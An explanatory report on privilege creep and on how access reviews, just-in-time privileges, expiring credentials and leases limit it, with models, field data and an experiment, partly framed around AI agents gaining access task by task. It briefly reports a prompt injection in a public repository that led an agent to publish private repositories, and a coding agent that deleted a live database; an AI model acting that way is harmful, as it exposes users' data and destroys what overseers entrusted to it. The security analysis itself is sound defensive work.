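# How well access reviews, just-in-time privileges, expiring credentials and disposable sandboxes stop access from accumulating

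## What accumulates, and what are these controls supposed to do about it?

Access control is the part of computer security that governs what people and programs may do with an organisation's data and machines. Organisations find it easier to give access than to take it back, so unneeded access tends to build up. They respond with periodic reviews, temporary privileges, expiring credentials, and computing environments deleted after use. How well these measures work now matters to AI safety too, because companies have begun giving access to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by choosing and calling software tools.

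An employee might join a company in accounts payable, move to purchasing two years later and end up in internal audit. At each move, her new manager asks IT for the access the new job needs, and IT grants it within a day. Nobody asks IT to remove the old access. In her third job she can enter an invoice, approve the purchase behind it and audit the payment, although the company separated those jobs so that the people in them would check one another's work. She has done nothing wrong, and no single decision looks like a mistake.

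Something close to this happened at the French bank Société Générale, which reported a trading loss of $7.2 billion in 2008. According to Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2009) in *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management*, the trader had previously monitored trades in a compliance job. He kept access rights from that job and used them, along with what he had learned there, to trade far beyond company limits.

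An AI agent can accumulate excess access in an afternoon. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The user first asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository (a project's store of code and records), which takes two read-only tools. The next task is to fix a failing build, so the agent needs permission to write code. The one after that may involve another repository. If the user adds a permission each time and the agent keeps them all, it ends the day with far more access than any one task required. If the user instead starts by giving it one of GitHub's older, broad access tokens, that token covers all the repositories open to the user and makes roughly 40 tools available, including 16 with write access.

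An *access right* is permission for a person or program to perform a specific operation on a specific resource, such as reading one folder. "Entitlement", "authorisation" and "permission" mean the same thing. A *credential* is the password, key, token or certificate that a holder presents to use access rights, and one credential may carry thousands of them. *Standing access* is an access right that is usable at all times, whether or not a task needs it. *Excess access* is any access right the holder does not need for current work. Standing access is often also excess, but not always, since an engineer on call may need a standing right to restart a server. *Privilege creep* is the growth of excess access as people and programs gain new rights and keep old ones.

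Security engineers judge whether access is excessive by the principle of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it among eight design principles, under which every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder mainly wanted to limit damage, since an accident or error can then reach only as far as the privileges of whoever caused it. They also wanted to shorten investigations, since fewer programs could be responsible for the misuse of a privilege.

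The principle assumes that somebody knows what the job is. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, whereas an agent's needs become clear only once the user types a request. In their example, a user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 of a software project and then asks for a summary of the same issue. Wiping the agent's working memory between the two requests and working out its permissions afresh is secure, but the agent loses everything it had learned. Keeping the memory means deciding which permissions to keep while that memory still contains material from untrusted sources.

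### Why grants outlast needs

When an employee lacks access to a file, she notices as soon as she tries to open it and calls the help desk, where somebody fixes the problem, but excess access disturbs nobody. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly observed that when a protection mechanism is faulty, a wrong refusal is likely to be "quickly detected", while a wrong permission "may go unnoticed in normal use".

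The same holds for the people who administer access. Bauer and colleagues interviewed 13 administrators at five organisations about the buildings or file systems they managed. Six described occasions when nobody had told them about a staff change that should have changed someone's access. One network administrator disabled accounts as soon as he heard that the holder had left, and got complaints because the department had put somebody else on the old account. Another administrator set temporary staff's access to expire on an end date, and somebody was locked out when a manager forgot to tell him about a change of plan. The sample is small and contains no commercial companies. Still, in both stories the complaint came from someone who had lost access, which teaches administrators to leave access in place.

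Access does not always outlast the need for it, though. At one university in the same study, the swipe-card system drew on the registrar's records, so people who left lost their access automatically. That worked because an office records when someone leaves a university, but often no one records when someone moves to another project or finishes with a piece of software.

### How much access goes unused

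Parkinson and colleagues cite two figures that are both narrower in meaning than they seem: accounts in cloud computing services used only 1% of their permissions, and 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privileges than they should.

The 1% figure comes from Microsoft's 2023 report on cloud permissions, as covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of Cloud Permissions Are Actively Used*. It includes both human users and "workload identities", the accounts that belong to software. Simons (2023) announced the report that March in *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks report now published*, writing that workload identities used less than 5% of their permissions and administrators with access to everything used less than 2%. Use was similarly low in Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021), where more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions.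 Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) puts the figure at 2% for 2023, across 209 million identities.

Identities use so few of their permissions largely because administrators grant rights in bundles. More than half of those 209 million identities were what Microsoft calls super identities, with access to every permission and every resource. Microsoft counted 51,000 permissions, up from 40,000 a year before. With so many identities, these must be kinds of permission, not individual grants. An account that holds every kind will use only a small fraction of them, however much its owner does. It also gains new rights whenever a cloud provider launches a service, without anyone deciding to grant them. The percentage therefore probably reflects the breadth of the bundles more than the number of forgotten grants.

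Microsoft's figures call for caution because it sells Entra Permissions Management, a product for finding and removing unused permissions. The data come from that product's customers, and both Simons's announcement and the 2024 report offer readers a free assessment with it. The 2024 report credits the product with a fall in inactive workload identities from 80% to 40% in one year, but gives no comparison with organisations that didn't use it. Tenable is also a security vendor, so the same caution applies to its *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026). That report found over-privileged roles open to Amazon's AI services at 18% of organisations.

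The GitHub figure dates from 2022 and comes from academic researchers with no product to sell. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically when, for example, somebody proposes a change to the code. Each run receives a temporary token, and at that time the token could write to the repository unless the workflow's author had added a line to restrict it. About 900 of the 447,000 workflows, or 0.2%, contained such a line, so the 99.8% is essentially the share of workflows that kept a permissive default. It does not compare the rights a workflow held with those it needed. Some workflows surely did need to write, since the researchers found their repositories by searching for events that GitHub's automation account had created.

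Changing a default can leave old privileges in place. In February 2023, GitHub made read-only tokens the default for new organisations and repositories but left existing ones unchanged (GitHub, 2023). That June, GitHub acknowledged that a significant number of workflows still ran with full write access they did not need.

Newer studies report lower numbers but use different definitions. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) reports that 71.2% of workflows in a much smaller sample still lacked the restricting line. Since the default changed, a missing line no longer proves that the token can write. The most recent count is in *Granite* by Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025), whose current data date from October 2026. They examined 12,915 jobs (a job is a series of steps within a workflow) from very popular repositories and classed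 46.3% as over-privileged, meaning that at least one step would hold a permission that only another step needs. The drop from 99.8% does not show progress, because the two studies counted different things. The definition also makes a large difference within a single study. When Moazen and colleagues ran 39 of the jobs they had flagged, 38 contained a step that did not use all its permissions. When they excluded three read permissions that expose nothing on a public repository, the count fell to 14.

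These figures show that a great deal of excess access exists, much of it there from the start because of broad defaults and bundles. A GitHub workflow, for example, has its excess access from the first run, and GitHub cancels the token when the job ends. None of the figures measures how much more access accumulates through privilege creep.

Some unused rights are still needed. Bauer and colleagues interviewed a man who ran a laboratory full of expensive equipment. He wanted few people to have everyday access, but in a fire he would have trusted many more to go in and shut the machines down. Such a right might go unused for decades. Microsoft classes an identity as inactive after 90 days without activity, so an account used only for preparing annual accounts or for disaster recovery counts as inactive for most of the year.

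Moazen and colleagues made a rare check of whether unused permissions were also unneeded. For ten uses of ready-made workflow components, a code-analysis tool had listed permissions that the components did not use in test runs. The researchers read the source code and found that in six cases the component could never need the permission. In the other four, the need depended on circumstances. One component, for instance, proposes a change only if the job has modified some files. Ten cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that when 99% of permissions are unused, it does not follow that 99% can be removed. A holder can also use a right without needing it, as when an AI agent picks a powerful tool where a weaker one would do.

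### The ratcheting argument

A ratchet is a wheel that turns one way and catches when pushed back. *Ratcheting*, applied to access, is growth that comes from keeping gains more reliably than reversing them. One argument about AI risk builds on it:

1. AI agents acquire access for local reasons, a little at a time, to get particular tasks done.
2. They, and the people who run them, give little of it back.
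3. The total therefore grows, although nobody planned it.
4. A large total is dangerous.

The argument applies even if each grant is sensible and no agent's own list of rights looks alarming. It doesn't require an AI system that wants power or a person who intends to give it any.

Agents acquire access for local reasons, as the coding assistant above does every time. Whether they give it back is an empirical question, and their total access keeps growing only if they gain it faster than they lose it. The argument that this happens is plausible mostly because of what we know about human organisations. Parkinson and colleagues come close to stating the worry for agents when they warn that "individually reasonable additions can accumulate into over-entitlement", but they offer this as a reason for owners to keep reviewing what they approve and don't measure it.

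The danger of a large total depends on its size and, as Parkinson and colleagues stress, on which abilities are combined. An agent that can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send messages out is vulnerable in a way that an agent with only one of those abilities is not. Security researchers have reported such a case, in which a malicious instruction in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing them. This partly supports the fourth premise, but the harm came from one over-broad credential and one attacker. The ratcheting argument also requires that modest rights spread over many agents add up to something dangerous.

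Access reviews, temporary privileges, expiring credentials and disposable environments all affect whether the premise that little access is given back holds. They do not stop agents from acquiring access for local reasons or make a given amount of access safer. If they return enough access, the total stops growing and the argument fails, even if its other premises are true.

### Four controls and four tests

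In an *access review*, a responsible person, usually a manager or the system's owner, checks existing access rights at set intervals and either confirms each one or revokes it, which means ending it before it would end by itself. Access reviews are also called recertification, certification or attestation.

*Just-in-time access* replaces a standing right with a temporary one, which a person or program requests for a task and loses after a set time. Between tasks, they keep only the ability to request it.

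*Credential expiry* makes a password, key, token or certificate stop working after a set time, the *expiry period*, unless somebody renews it. Many organisations pair expiry with *rotation*, which replaces the old credential with a new one that has the same access rights.

A *disposable sandbox* is an isolated computing environment that its operator deletes after a task, without having to work out which of its contents are still needed.

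Four questions help in judging the evidence on each of these.

- Does the control cover every right? One administrator in the interviews by Bauer and colleagues could look up a named person's access but had no way to list everyone who could enter a given room. Indirect rights are harder still. Saltzer and Schroeder imagine asking whether a user called O'Hara could get at a certain file. It is not enough to check whether he has access now, because he may be able to change the list of who has access, or to change who may change that list.

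- Does it remove the unneeded rights? For a review, the useful number is the *catch rate*, the share of excess access rights present at the review that the review removes. A control that removes needed rights as well will soon meet the complaints described above, and administrators will work around it.

- Does it act fast enough? With a yearly review, a right that becomes unneeded the day after one review survives for almost twelve months, which is a long time for an agent whose task took ten minutes. Acting at once has a price too. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that cutting off a user in the middle of work may be severely disruptive, while letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the file turns out to be sensitive.

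- Does it also remove what the holder made with the right? Moazen and colleagues describe attacks in 2026 in which malicious code, hidden in packages that a workflow step ran, took the job's token and used its write permission to save stolen secrets in the victims' own repositories. GitHub cancels such a token as soon as the job ends, but the saved secrets stay where the attackers put them.

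## How much removal does it take to stop access from building up?

A review can miss most of the excess access and still stop the total from growing, provided it removes more when there is more to remove. An illustrative model with invented numbers shows why, and how high the total can climb before it stops.

### Reviews that miss some rights

Suppose an organisation gains excess rights at a steady rate of λ a month. Every T months a reviewer goes through all access rights and removes a share p of the excess ones, p being the catch rate. If S(n) is the number of excess rights just before review n, then

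S(n+1) = (1 − p) × S(n) + λT

Here (1 − p) × S(n) is what the review leaves behind, and λT is what arrives before the next one. The total stops growing once each review removes as many rights as arrive between reviews, which happens when pS = λT. It therefore settles at

S = λT / p

With 10 new excess rights a month and quarterly reviews, 30 accumulate between reviews. The table shows the levels at which the total settles.

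| Time between reviews | Catch rate | Excess rights just before a review | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 30 | 0 |
| 3 months | 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 3 months | 5% | 600 | 570 |
| 1 month | 5% | 200 | 190 |

Reviews that miss half of the excess rights only double the peak, but a 5% catch rate multiplies it by 20. Low catch rates are at least plausible, since Microsoft, which sells review software, describes access reviews as "often a checkbox exercise" in which reviewers get long lists with little context and end up rubber-stamping them. Monthly reviews at a 5% catch rate still leave a peak of 200. Getting the peak down to 30 through frequency alone would take 80 reviews a year, and reviewers would have to stay just as careful while doing 20 times the work.

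With a low catch rate, the number of excess rights also takes a long time to approach its ceiling. Starting from zero, quarterly reviews that catch 5% of excess rights leave 111 just before the fourth review, compared with 120 without reviews. That difference would be hard to notice in the first year's figures. After ten years, the totals are 523 with reviews and 1,200 without.

The ceiling is proportional to λ, the rate at which excess rights arrive. If AI agents bring them in ten times as fast, the ceiling is ten times as high, and if the rate keeps rising, so does the total. If reviewers only have time to remove a fixed number of rights in each period and more than that arrive, there is no ceiling.

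There isn't one if p is zero, either. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep their memory and permissions from one session to the next, suggests that research on such agents is close to this case. Only 72 of the works deal with authority. The survey found mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for revoking them dynamically or letting them expire with age. Companies that deploy agents may add their own revocation or expiry mechanisms.

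### Rights that no review catches

So far, every excess right has had the same chance of removal at every review. Real reviewers probably overlook some rights for the same reason each time. If they never recognise a fifth of excess rights as excess, the number of those rights grows by 2 a month without limit and reaches 240 after ten years.

The other 8 a month behave as before. With quarterly reviews that catch half of them, they settle at a peak of 48, so the organisation has 288 excess rights just before a review in year ten. Perfect reviews of the recognisable rights would reduce the total only to 264, and more frequent reviews wouldn't help much either. In this case, excess rights keep building up despite the reviews.

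It is also hard to notice. By year ten, each review has been removing 24 rights for years, so the process looks healthy. But the true catch rate has fallen from 40% at the first review (12 of 30) to 8% (24 of 288), even though the reviewers are as careful as before. An organisation that measures its catch rate only against the excess rights it knows about will keep getting 50%.

Forgotten accounts are one likely source of such rights. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) describes a breach at Microsoft in which the attacker got in through an old test account that had accumulated elevated privileges over the years.

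A list of current rights can leave out access that an account regularly regains. Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, studied software accounts in one large organisation's Azure cloud. Parisel describes an account that can only read today but has repeatedly moved through stronger roles, up to full ownership. A reviewer who checks only its current rights would consider it harmless. Parisel found persistent patterns of this type across 18 separate observation windows, and calls a pattern a ratchet if at least one change of rights has no direct way back. The name can mislead here, because these accounts do return to their weaker roles by a longer route, so the finding isn't evidence that access grows endlessly.

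Some never-recognised rights disappear when the organisation shuts down the system they apply to. A model in which a fifth of rights are permanent leaves this out.

### Rights that end unless somebody renews them

Expiry limits how long each right lasts, and a result from queueing theory relates that duration to the number of rights that build up. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) gives it as L = λW, where the average number of items in a system (L) equals their average arrival rate (λ) times the average time each one stays (W). In the paper's example, a wine lover has about 160 bottles in her cellar and buys 96 a year, so each bottle stays there for an average of 1.67 years. For access, the average number of excess rights equals the rate at which rights become excess times the average time they remain so.

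Suppose that a right expires after a period E and that somebody renews it with probability r even though nobody needs it. It lasts one period for certain, a second with probability r, a third with probability r², and so on. The expected number of periods is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r), so the expected lifetime is

W = E / (1 − r)

If people renew half of the unneeded rights each time they expire, an unneeded right lasts two expiry periods on average. If they renew 95%, it lasts 20 periods, which is five years when rights expire every three months. At 10 new unneeded rights a month, the total then comes to 600.

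Quarterly reviews with a 5% catch rate also peak at 600 excess rights, because failing to revoke 95% of unneeded rights is nearly the same as renewing 95% of them, differing only in timing. The review model averages 585, since a right becomes excess, on average, halfway between two reviews. If rights also become unneeded halfway through their expiry periods, the average under expiry is 585 too.

Shorter periods help a great deal if r stays the same. An hourly credential that people renew 95% of the time lasts 20 hours after the need has ended. But nobody approves renewals by hand every hour, so a program does it. If the program doesn't check whether anyone still needs the access, r is 1 and the access never ends.

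Little's law doesn't cover that case. *A Proof for the Queuing Formula* (Little, 1961) assumes that the averages are finite and the process is statistically steady. A right that nobody ever removes has no finite lifetime, and a total that keeps growing isn't steady. But Little and Graves show that the law holds exactly, however irregular the arrivals, over any period that begins and ends with the system empty, such as a supermarket's day from opening to closing. The same applies to an agent whose rights all end with its job. If it gains 40 rights during an eight-hour job and each lingers for three hours after its last use, the agent has 15 excess rights on average while it works.

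### When nobody acts

The main difference between a review and an expiry date is that when nobody acts, a typical review leaves access in place, while an expiry date removes it.

An organisation can change this default without changing anything else. In the review tool in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, administrators choose what happens to access that reviewers haven't dealt with by the deadline. The tool can leave it unchanged, approve it, remove it or follow an automatic recommendation.

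Suppose reviewers answer for half of the excess rights and revoke half of those. If unanswered rights stay in place, the catch rate is 25% and the excess peaks at 120 rights in the quarterly model. If unanswered rights end, the catch rate is 75% and the peak is 40, with no extra effort from the reviewers. If reviewers stop answering altogether, the excess grows by 10 rights a month indefinitely when unanswered rights stay, but never exceeds 30 when they end.

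Automatic renewal can undo the advantage of expiry. Microsoft lets administrators set an expiry date for Microsoft 365 groups, which colleagues use to share mail, files and chat channels. The system automatically renews a group that has had recent activity, and one member visiting a channel or viewing a file is enough. That is a reasonable sign that somebody uses the group, but very weak evidence that all its members still need the access it gives them.

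### Leases

Computer scientists who work on distributed systems, in which many machines cooperate over a network, have used rights that expire by default, called leases, since the 1980s. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) applies them to workstations that keep local copies of a server's files. Checking with the server before every read is slow, and relying on the server to announce changes fails when a message gets lost. Instead, the server issues a lease with each file, which guarantees that nobody can change the file for a set time, such as ten seconds, without the leaseholder's approval. If the leaseholder crashes, the server waits for the lease to run out.

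In the workload that Gray and Cheriton measured, a ten-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies consistent to a tenth of what checking every read would cause. The server's total load was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never ended. This result doesn't apply directly to access rights, because the workstations renewed their leases without anyone judging whether the leases were needed. Gray and Cheriton noted a related drawback, which is that a machine that renews its leases in advance keeps doing so while idle.

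Lui, Misra and Rubenstein later compared timeouts with explicit removal in *On the Robustness of Soft State Protocols*. They modelled network connections and found that explicit removal works better when designers know the conditions in advance, but timeouts work better when conditions turn out worse than expected. In one scenario, an attacker reserves places on a server and leaves without releasing them. When such requests made up 10% of traffic, a server that relied on explicit removal, with a long timeout as a backup, turned away close to 30% of requests. A server with a timeout 100 times shorter performed far better, even when attack requests made up 30% of traffic.

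An organisation can combine explicit removal with expiry. Ji, Ge and colleagues (2007), in *A Comparison of Hard-State and Soft-State Signaling Protocols*, found that adding explicit removal to a timeout improved results substantially with few extra messages. For access rights, the equivalent is to revoke a right as soon as somebody knows it is no longer needed, and to let expiry remove the rights that everybody forgot.

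*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes leases for everything an agent may do. When an agent passes a right to another agent, it can shorten the remaining time but not extend it. An agent that needs a right for months must renew it repeatedly, and each renewal leaves a record, so an organisation could at least see how often it renews. Parkinson and colleagues would use such records to adjust the rights an agent holds permanently. If an agent has temporarily borrowed the same right in enough of its recent tasks, the owner receives a proposal to make that right permanent. Permanent rights that go unused are considered for removal. They add that frequent use is evidence that the agent needs the right, not that permanent access is safe.

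### What a count of rights leaves out

In the model, the right to read a lunch menu counts as much as the right to delete all backups. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a measure that can weight them differently. The basic version counts the rights that an agent could use but doesn't need at each step of its task, and adds up the counts. Suppose an agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, and each step needs a different right. If it holds all three rights throughout, it has two unneeded rights at each step and scores 6. If it gains each right when needed and keeps it, it scores 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each right ends with its step, it scores 0. A second version multiplies each unneeded right by a weight for its danger and by how long it lasts. Somebody has to choose the weights, though, and a sum can't capture rights that are dangerous only in combination.

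Totals and averages also hide short peaks. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, considers a credential that still works for 60 seconds after its owner tries to revoke it. A person who makes one request a second could make 60 unauthorised requests, but an agent that makes 100 a second could make 6,000. One such minute barely changes the average number of excess rights. Parakhin, who works at the identity company Okta, proposes credentials that expire after a set number of uses. In simulations with a limit of 50, the agent never made more than 50 unauthorised calls, however fast it worked. The limit applies to each right separately, so an agent with many rights could make more. A single call may also do serious damage, as in Parakhin's example of a coding agent that deleted a company's live database.

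The model also leaves out the harm of removing rights that people need. Judged only by the number of excess rights, the best policy would be to revoke everything every night. This is also why ending rights when reviewers don't answer looked far better than keeping them. If the organisation has another 1,000 rights that people need, and reviewers don't answer for half of them, that policy removes 500 needed rights at the next review. Microsoft reduces the damage for its groups by emailing owners 30 days, 15 days and one day before a group expires, and by letting them restore it for 30 days after deletion. A team that opens its group once a year to prepare the annual accounts could still lose it if the owner ignores the emails.

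## Do periodic access reviews remove excess access?

According to the best field evidence available, each periodic review removes only a little excess access. Reviewers at one large European company revoked 1.2% of the access rights on their lists, while specialists who run such reviews believe that about a fifth of rights are excess. However, the two figures come from different sources, and participants in an experiment caught about three-quarters of the excess rights they were shown.

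### How a review campaign works

An access review starts with an inventory. The access team collects accounts and rights from the organisation's applications and matches them to staff records of each person's job and department. In *Maintain High-Quality Access Control Policies*, Kern, Baumer and colleagues describe a financial company where 7,344 people had 219,300 accounts in 662 applications. Its records contained 3.7 million assignments of a right to a person. Almost a third were redundant because the person already had the same right by another route, such as a role that everyone in a department receives. Without the redundant assignments, each person still had about 345 different rights on average.

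Next, the team decides who will review what. Line managers know what their staff do, and application owners know what each right allows, but few people know both. Each reviewer receives a list of names and rights and marks every entry "keep" or "revoke". In a large organisation, hundreds of reviewers may share more than 100,000 entries, according to *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024).

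When the reviewers have finished or the deadline has passed, the organisation carries out the revocations. A central system can do this automatically in the applications it controls. Elsewhere, somebody has to ask an administrator to remove the right by hand. The organisation then files a record for its auditors of who decided what and when. Some organisations haven't finished one campaign by the time the next begins.

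### What the rules require

Auditors are a major reason companies hold access reviews. Kern and colleagues interviewed access specialists at five companies, plus two consultants who had worked for about 60 more. Regulation or customers' demands often led companies to hold reviews. Several interviewees said that reviewers regard the job as "penalty work" and that nobody could make them do it without outside pressure.

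Baumer and colleagues name the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 as one of the laws that create that pressure. It requires managers of companies listed in the US to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. The Act doesn't mention access reviews, but companies hold them to show that those controls work.

SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a control for reviewing accounts at a frequency each organisation sets, according to the text that Open Security Architecture reproduces. A separate control, which appears in STIG Viewer's *Review of User Privileges*, covers the privileges attached to those accounts. NIST includes this second control because an organisation's work, technology and threats change, so a privilege that was once justified may no longer be.

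The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires companies that handle payment cards to review all user accounts and their privileges, including outside vendors' accounts, at least once every six months. They must deal with any inappropriate access, and management must confirm that the remaining access is appropriate. This became mandatory on 31 March 2025. For accounts that software uses, each company sets the interval through its own risk analysis.

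Compliance assessors mostly check that the reviews took place. For software accounts, the test procedure on the reference site WithPCI is to interview staff and examine documented results "to verify that the reviews occur". Records of completed decisions look much the same whether or not the reviewers thought about them. An opinion column in SecurityWeek argues that companies finish their reviews on time and satisfy the auditor without lowering their risk.

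The payment-card standard goes further in neighbouring requirements. Assessors examine the access settings themselves to see whether people's privileges fit their jobs, and compare those privileges with documented approvals. The comparison with approvals catches rights that nobody approved, but a right that somebody properly approved five years ago will pass even if the holder needed it for only a year.

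### How many excess rights do reviewers catch?

The 1.2% comes from *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling*, a study first published in 2021 (Groll et al.) and included in Groll's 2025 dissertation. It covers a company with more than 15,000 employees that reviews access every quarter. In one campaign, 855 reviewers had 71,464 decisions to make about rights in 13 applications. They kept 67,116 of the rights (93.9%), revoked 887 (1.2%) and left 3,461 (4.8%) undecided, which can happen when a reviewer is ill or has technical problems.

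The study doesn't report how many of the 71,464 rights were excess. Baumer and colleagues asked ten specialists in Germany to estimate the share of excess rights in medium-sized and large organisations, and the average answer was 22.8%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. If Groll's company was typical, about 16,300 of its rights were excess, and the 887 revocations removed about 5% of them. The share removed would be lower if reviewers also revoked some rights that people needed.

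Under the model in the previous section, a company with these figures would accumulate about 19 review intervals' worth of excess access before the total stopped growing, or nearly five years' worth with quarterly reviews.

The estimate depends heavily on the 22.8% figure. Changing it by one standard deviation either way only puts the catch rate between about 4% and 8%, but Groll's company may differ from the specialists' typical organisation by much more than that. A company that has reviewed access every quarter for years may well have less excess access than most. If only 5% of its rights were excess, the same revocations would mean a catch rate of up to 25%, and the total would settle at about four intervals' worth.

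A low revocation rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, either. Once the amount of excess access in the model levels off, reviewers remove as much as is newly added, whatever share they catch. Two companies could therefore both revoke 1.2% every quarter, even if one has excellent reviewers and hardly any excess access while the other has poor reviewers and a lot of it. To tell them apart, someone has to check the rights that the reviewers kept.

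Groll and colleagues did some of this checking in one large application. They used software to pick out 33 suspicious approvals, and specialists from the company and its software supplier agreed that 30 were wrong. Reviewers had revoked 383 rights in that application, so this evidence shows only that they caught at most 93% of the excess rights. The researchers had set the software to pick out very few cases, so the true number of wrong approvals could be far higher. The 5% figure still rests on the specialists' estimate.

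That estimate may be biased. Seven of the ten specialists were consultants or engineers who build access management tools, and clients may be more likely to hire them when their access is poorly managed. Two of the four researchers worked at Nexis, which sells access review software, and Groll's group also worked with a supplier of such software. Independent figures are hard to get because companies rarely publish their access policies and logs, as *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) points out.

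There were almost four times as many undecided rights as revoked ones. If 22.8% of the undecided rights were excess and the company had ended them all, it would have removed about 790 more excess rights, nearly doubling the effect of the campaign, but it would also have removed about 2,670 needed rights.

### Why reviewers approve almost everything

Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, interviewed people about access reviews and identified five difficulties: scale, technical complexity, frequency, human error and exceptional cases. Ten specialists confirmed the list in a study by Baumer and colleagues, who describe technical complexity as a lack of knowledge.

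The average reviewer in Groll's campaign had to make 84 decisions, and the campaign covered only 13 applications. At the financial company with 345 rights per person, a manager with ten staff would have to make about 3,450 decisions if she reviewed each right separately.

A reviewer would also have to understand the rights she is reviewing. Kern and colleagues' interviewees described rights whose names were just numbers, rights with no description, and cases where nobody knew whom to ask. Even a reviewer who understands a right may not know enough about the person who holds it. In Groll's campaign, two employees had left the company during the previous month. Their manager knew this and marked their rights for removal. A system administrator reviewing four of their other rights didn't know they had left, and kept all four.

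Most people who review access have a different main job. The SecurityWeek column compares reviews to making managers walk around a theatre during the film to check everyone's ticket. Audits can make these interruptions more frequent. According to Baumer and colleagues, reviews are usually compulsory only once a year, but some organisations hold them quarterly, hoping not to fail for lack of participation.

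Some wrong approvals are slips. Groll's group looked into the suspicious decisions and found that reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided in a hurry. Other wrong approvals come from exceptions that a list of names and rights doesn't show. An employee may be covering for a colleague on leave or need temporary access for a training course. People who move to another department often keep doing some of their old work for a while, so one company in Kern and colleagues' interviews removed old rights only after a transition period. A reviewer who sees such a right has to know whether the transition is over.

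A reviewer who is unsure has good reasons to approve. People soon notice a wrong revocation, and Baumer and colleagues point out that the reviewer alone is responsible for it. She shares responsibility for a wrong approval with everyone who approved the same right in earlier reviews. Revoking a right also means acting against someone's wishes, often a coworker's.

Suppose a wrong revocation causes the reviewer nine times as much trouble as a wrong approval. To minimise her own trouble, she should revoke a right only if she is more than 90% sure that nobody needs it. She often knows so little that she will be that sure about few rights. If the specialists are right about the 22.8%, she could also approve everything without reading it and be correct 77% of the time.

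Employers may prefer reviewers to rubber-stamp access. At all the companies in Kern and colleagues' interviews, keeping the business running came first, and the teams in charge of access often tolerated excess rights rather than risk stopping someone from working. Rubber-stamping is therefore partly a response to what organisations reward, and better software may not stop it.

### An experiment with preselected answers

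Baumer and colleagues tested how people review access when most of these pressures are absent. They recruited 102 participants from a German university setting, mostly students with a background in business informatics or IT security. Each played the manager of an invented marketing department with graphic design, social media and events teams. A one-page description of the teams' work gave enough information to decide every case correctly. The participants reviewed 160 rights, half of them needed and half excess.

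The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups of 34. One group saw "keep" already selected for every right, another saw "revoke" already selected, and the third saw no answer selected. All participants could change any answer.

Participants took an average of 22 minutes per review and revoked an average of 70 rights. Excess rights fell from 50% of all rights to 21.6% of those that remained. The published averages imply that participants revoked about 61 of the 80 excess rights (76%) and about 9 of the 80 needed ones.

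| Preselected answer | Average time | Rights revoked | Excess rights revoked (of 80) | Needed rights revoked (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 67.5 | 60 | 8 |
| Keep | 19 minutes | 66.1 | 59 | 7 |
| Revoke | 21 minutes | 77.2 | 64 | 13 |

The last two columns are calculated from each group's average number of revocations and average accuracy. Baumer and colleagues measured accuracy as the average of the share of needed rights that people still had and the share of unneeded rights that they didn't have.

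Preselecting "revoke" produced about ten more revocations than preselecting nothing, but roughly half of the extra ones removed needed rights. Accuracy was 89.4% with "revoke" preselected and 91.9% with nothing preselected, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Baumer and colleagues write that the "revoke" group removed fewer excess rights, because its average remaining excess share was slightly higher (22.9% against 21.0%). But their figures for revocations and accuracy imply that it removed more. The share averages individual results, which varied widely in this group, and one of its participants revoked everything.

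Preselecting "keep" saved time but hardly changed the decisions. This may be because people lean towards keeping what already exists. Even with nothing preselected, participants kept 57.8% of the rights, though they should have kept 50%.

At a catch rate of 76%, excess access would peak at 1.3 times the amount that builds up between reviews, compared with 19 times at the field estimate. Part of the gap may come from error in that estimate, but the two situations also differed greatly. The students had all the necessary information on one page and could finish the task in one sitting. Half of the rights were excess, so the students had good reason to look for them, and no colleague would complain if they made a mistake.

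If Groll's reviewers had performed like the students, and 22.8% of the rights had been excess, they would have revoked about 12,400 excess rights and 6,400 needed ones in a single campaign. Few companies would accept losing that many needed rights every quarter. A reviewer at a company who is afraid of revoking too much will catch less excess access than the students did, even with the same information.

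### Do the proposed improvements work?

Records of actual use can give reviewers better information. A reviewer who sees that nobody has used a right for a year has a reason to revoke it and evidence to cite if the holder complains. Kern and colleagues describe several methods that compare access logs with existing rights, but they had no logs from the financial company in their case study. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* describes OPMonitor, a research system that uses logs to work out which rights people need and flags the rest. It can find excess rights that a check against rules written in advance would miss. None of this evidence measures what share of excess rights reviewers catch with and without usage data, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Usage data also make emergency rights look excessive, because those rights are rarely used.

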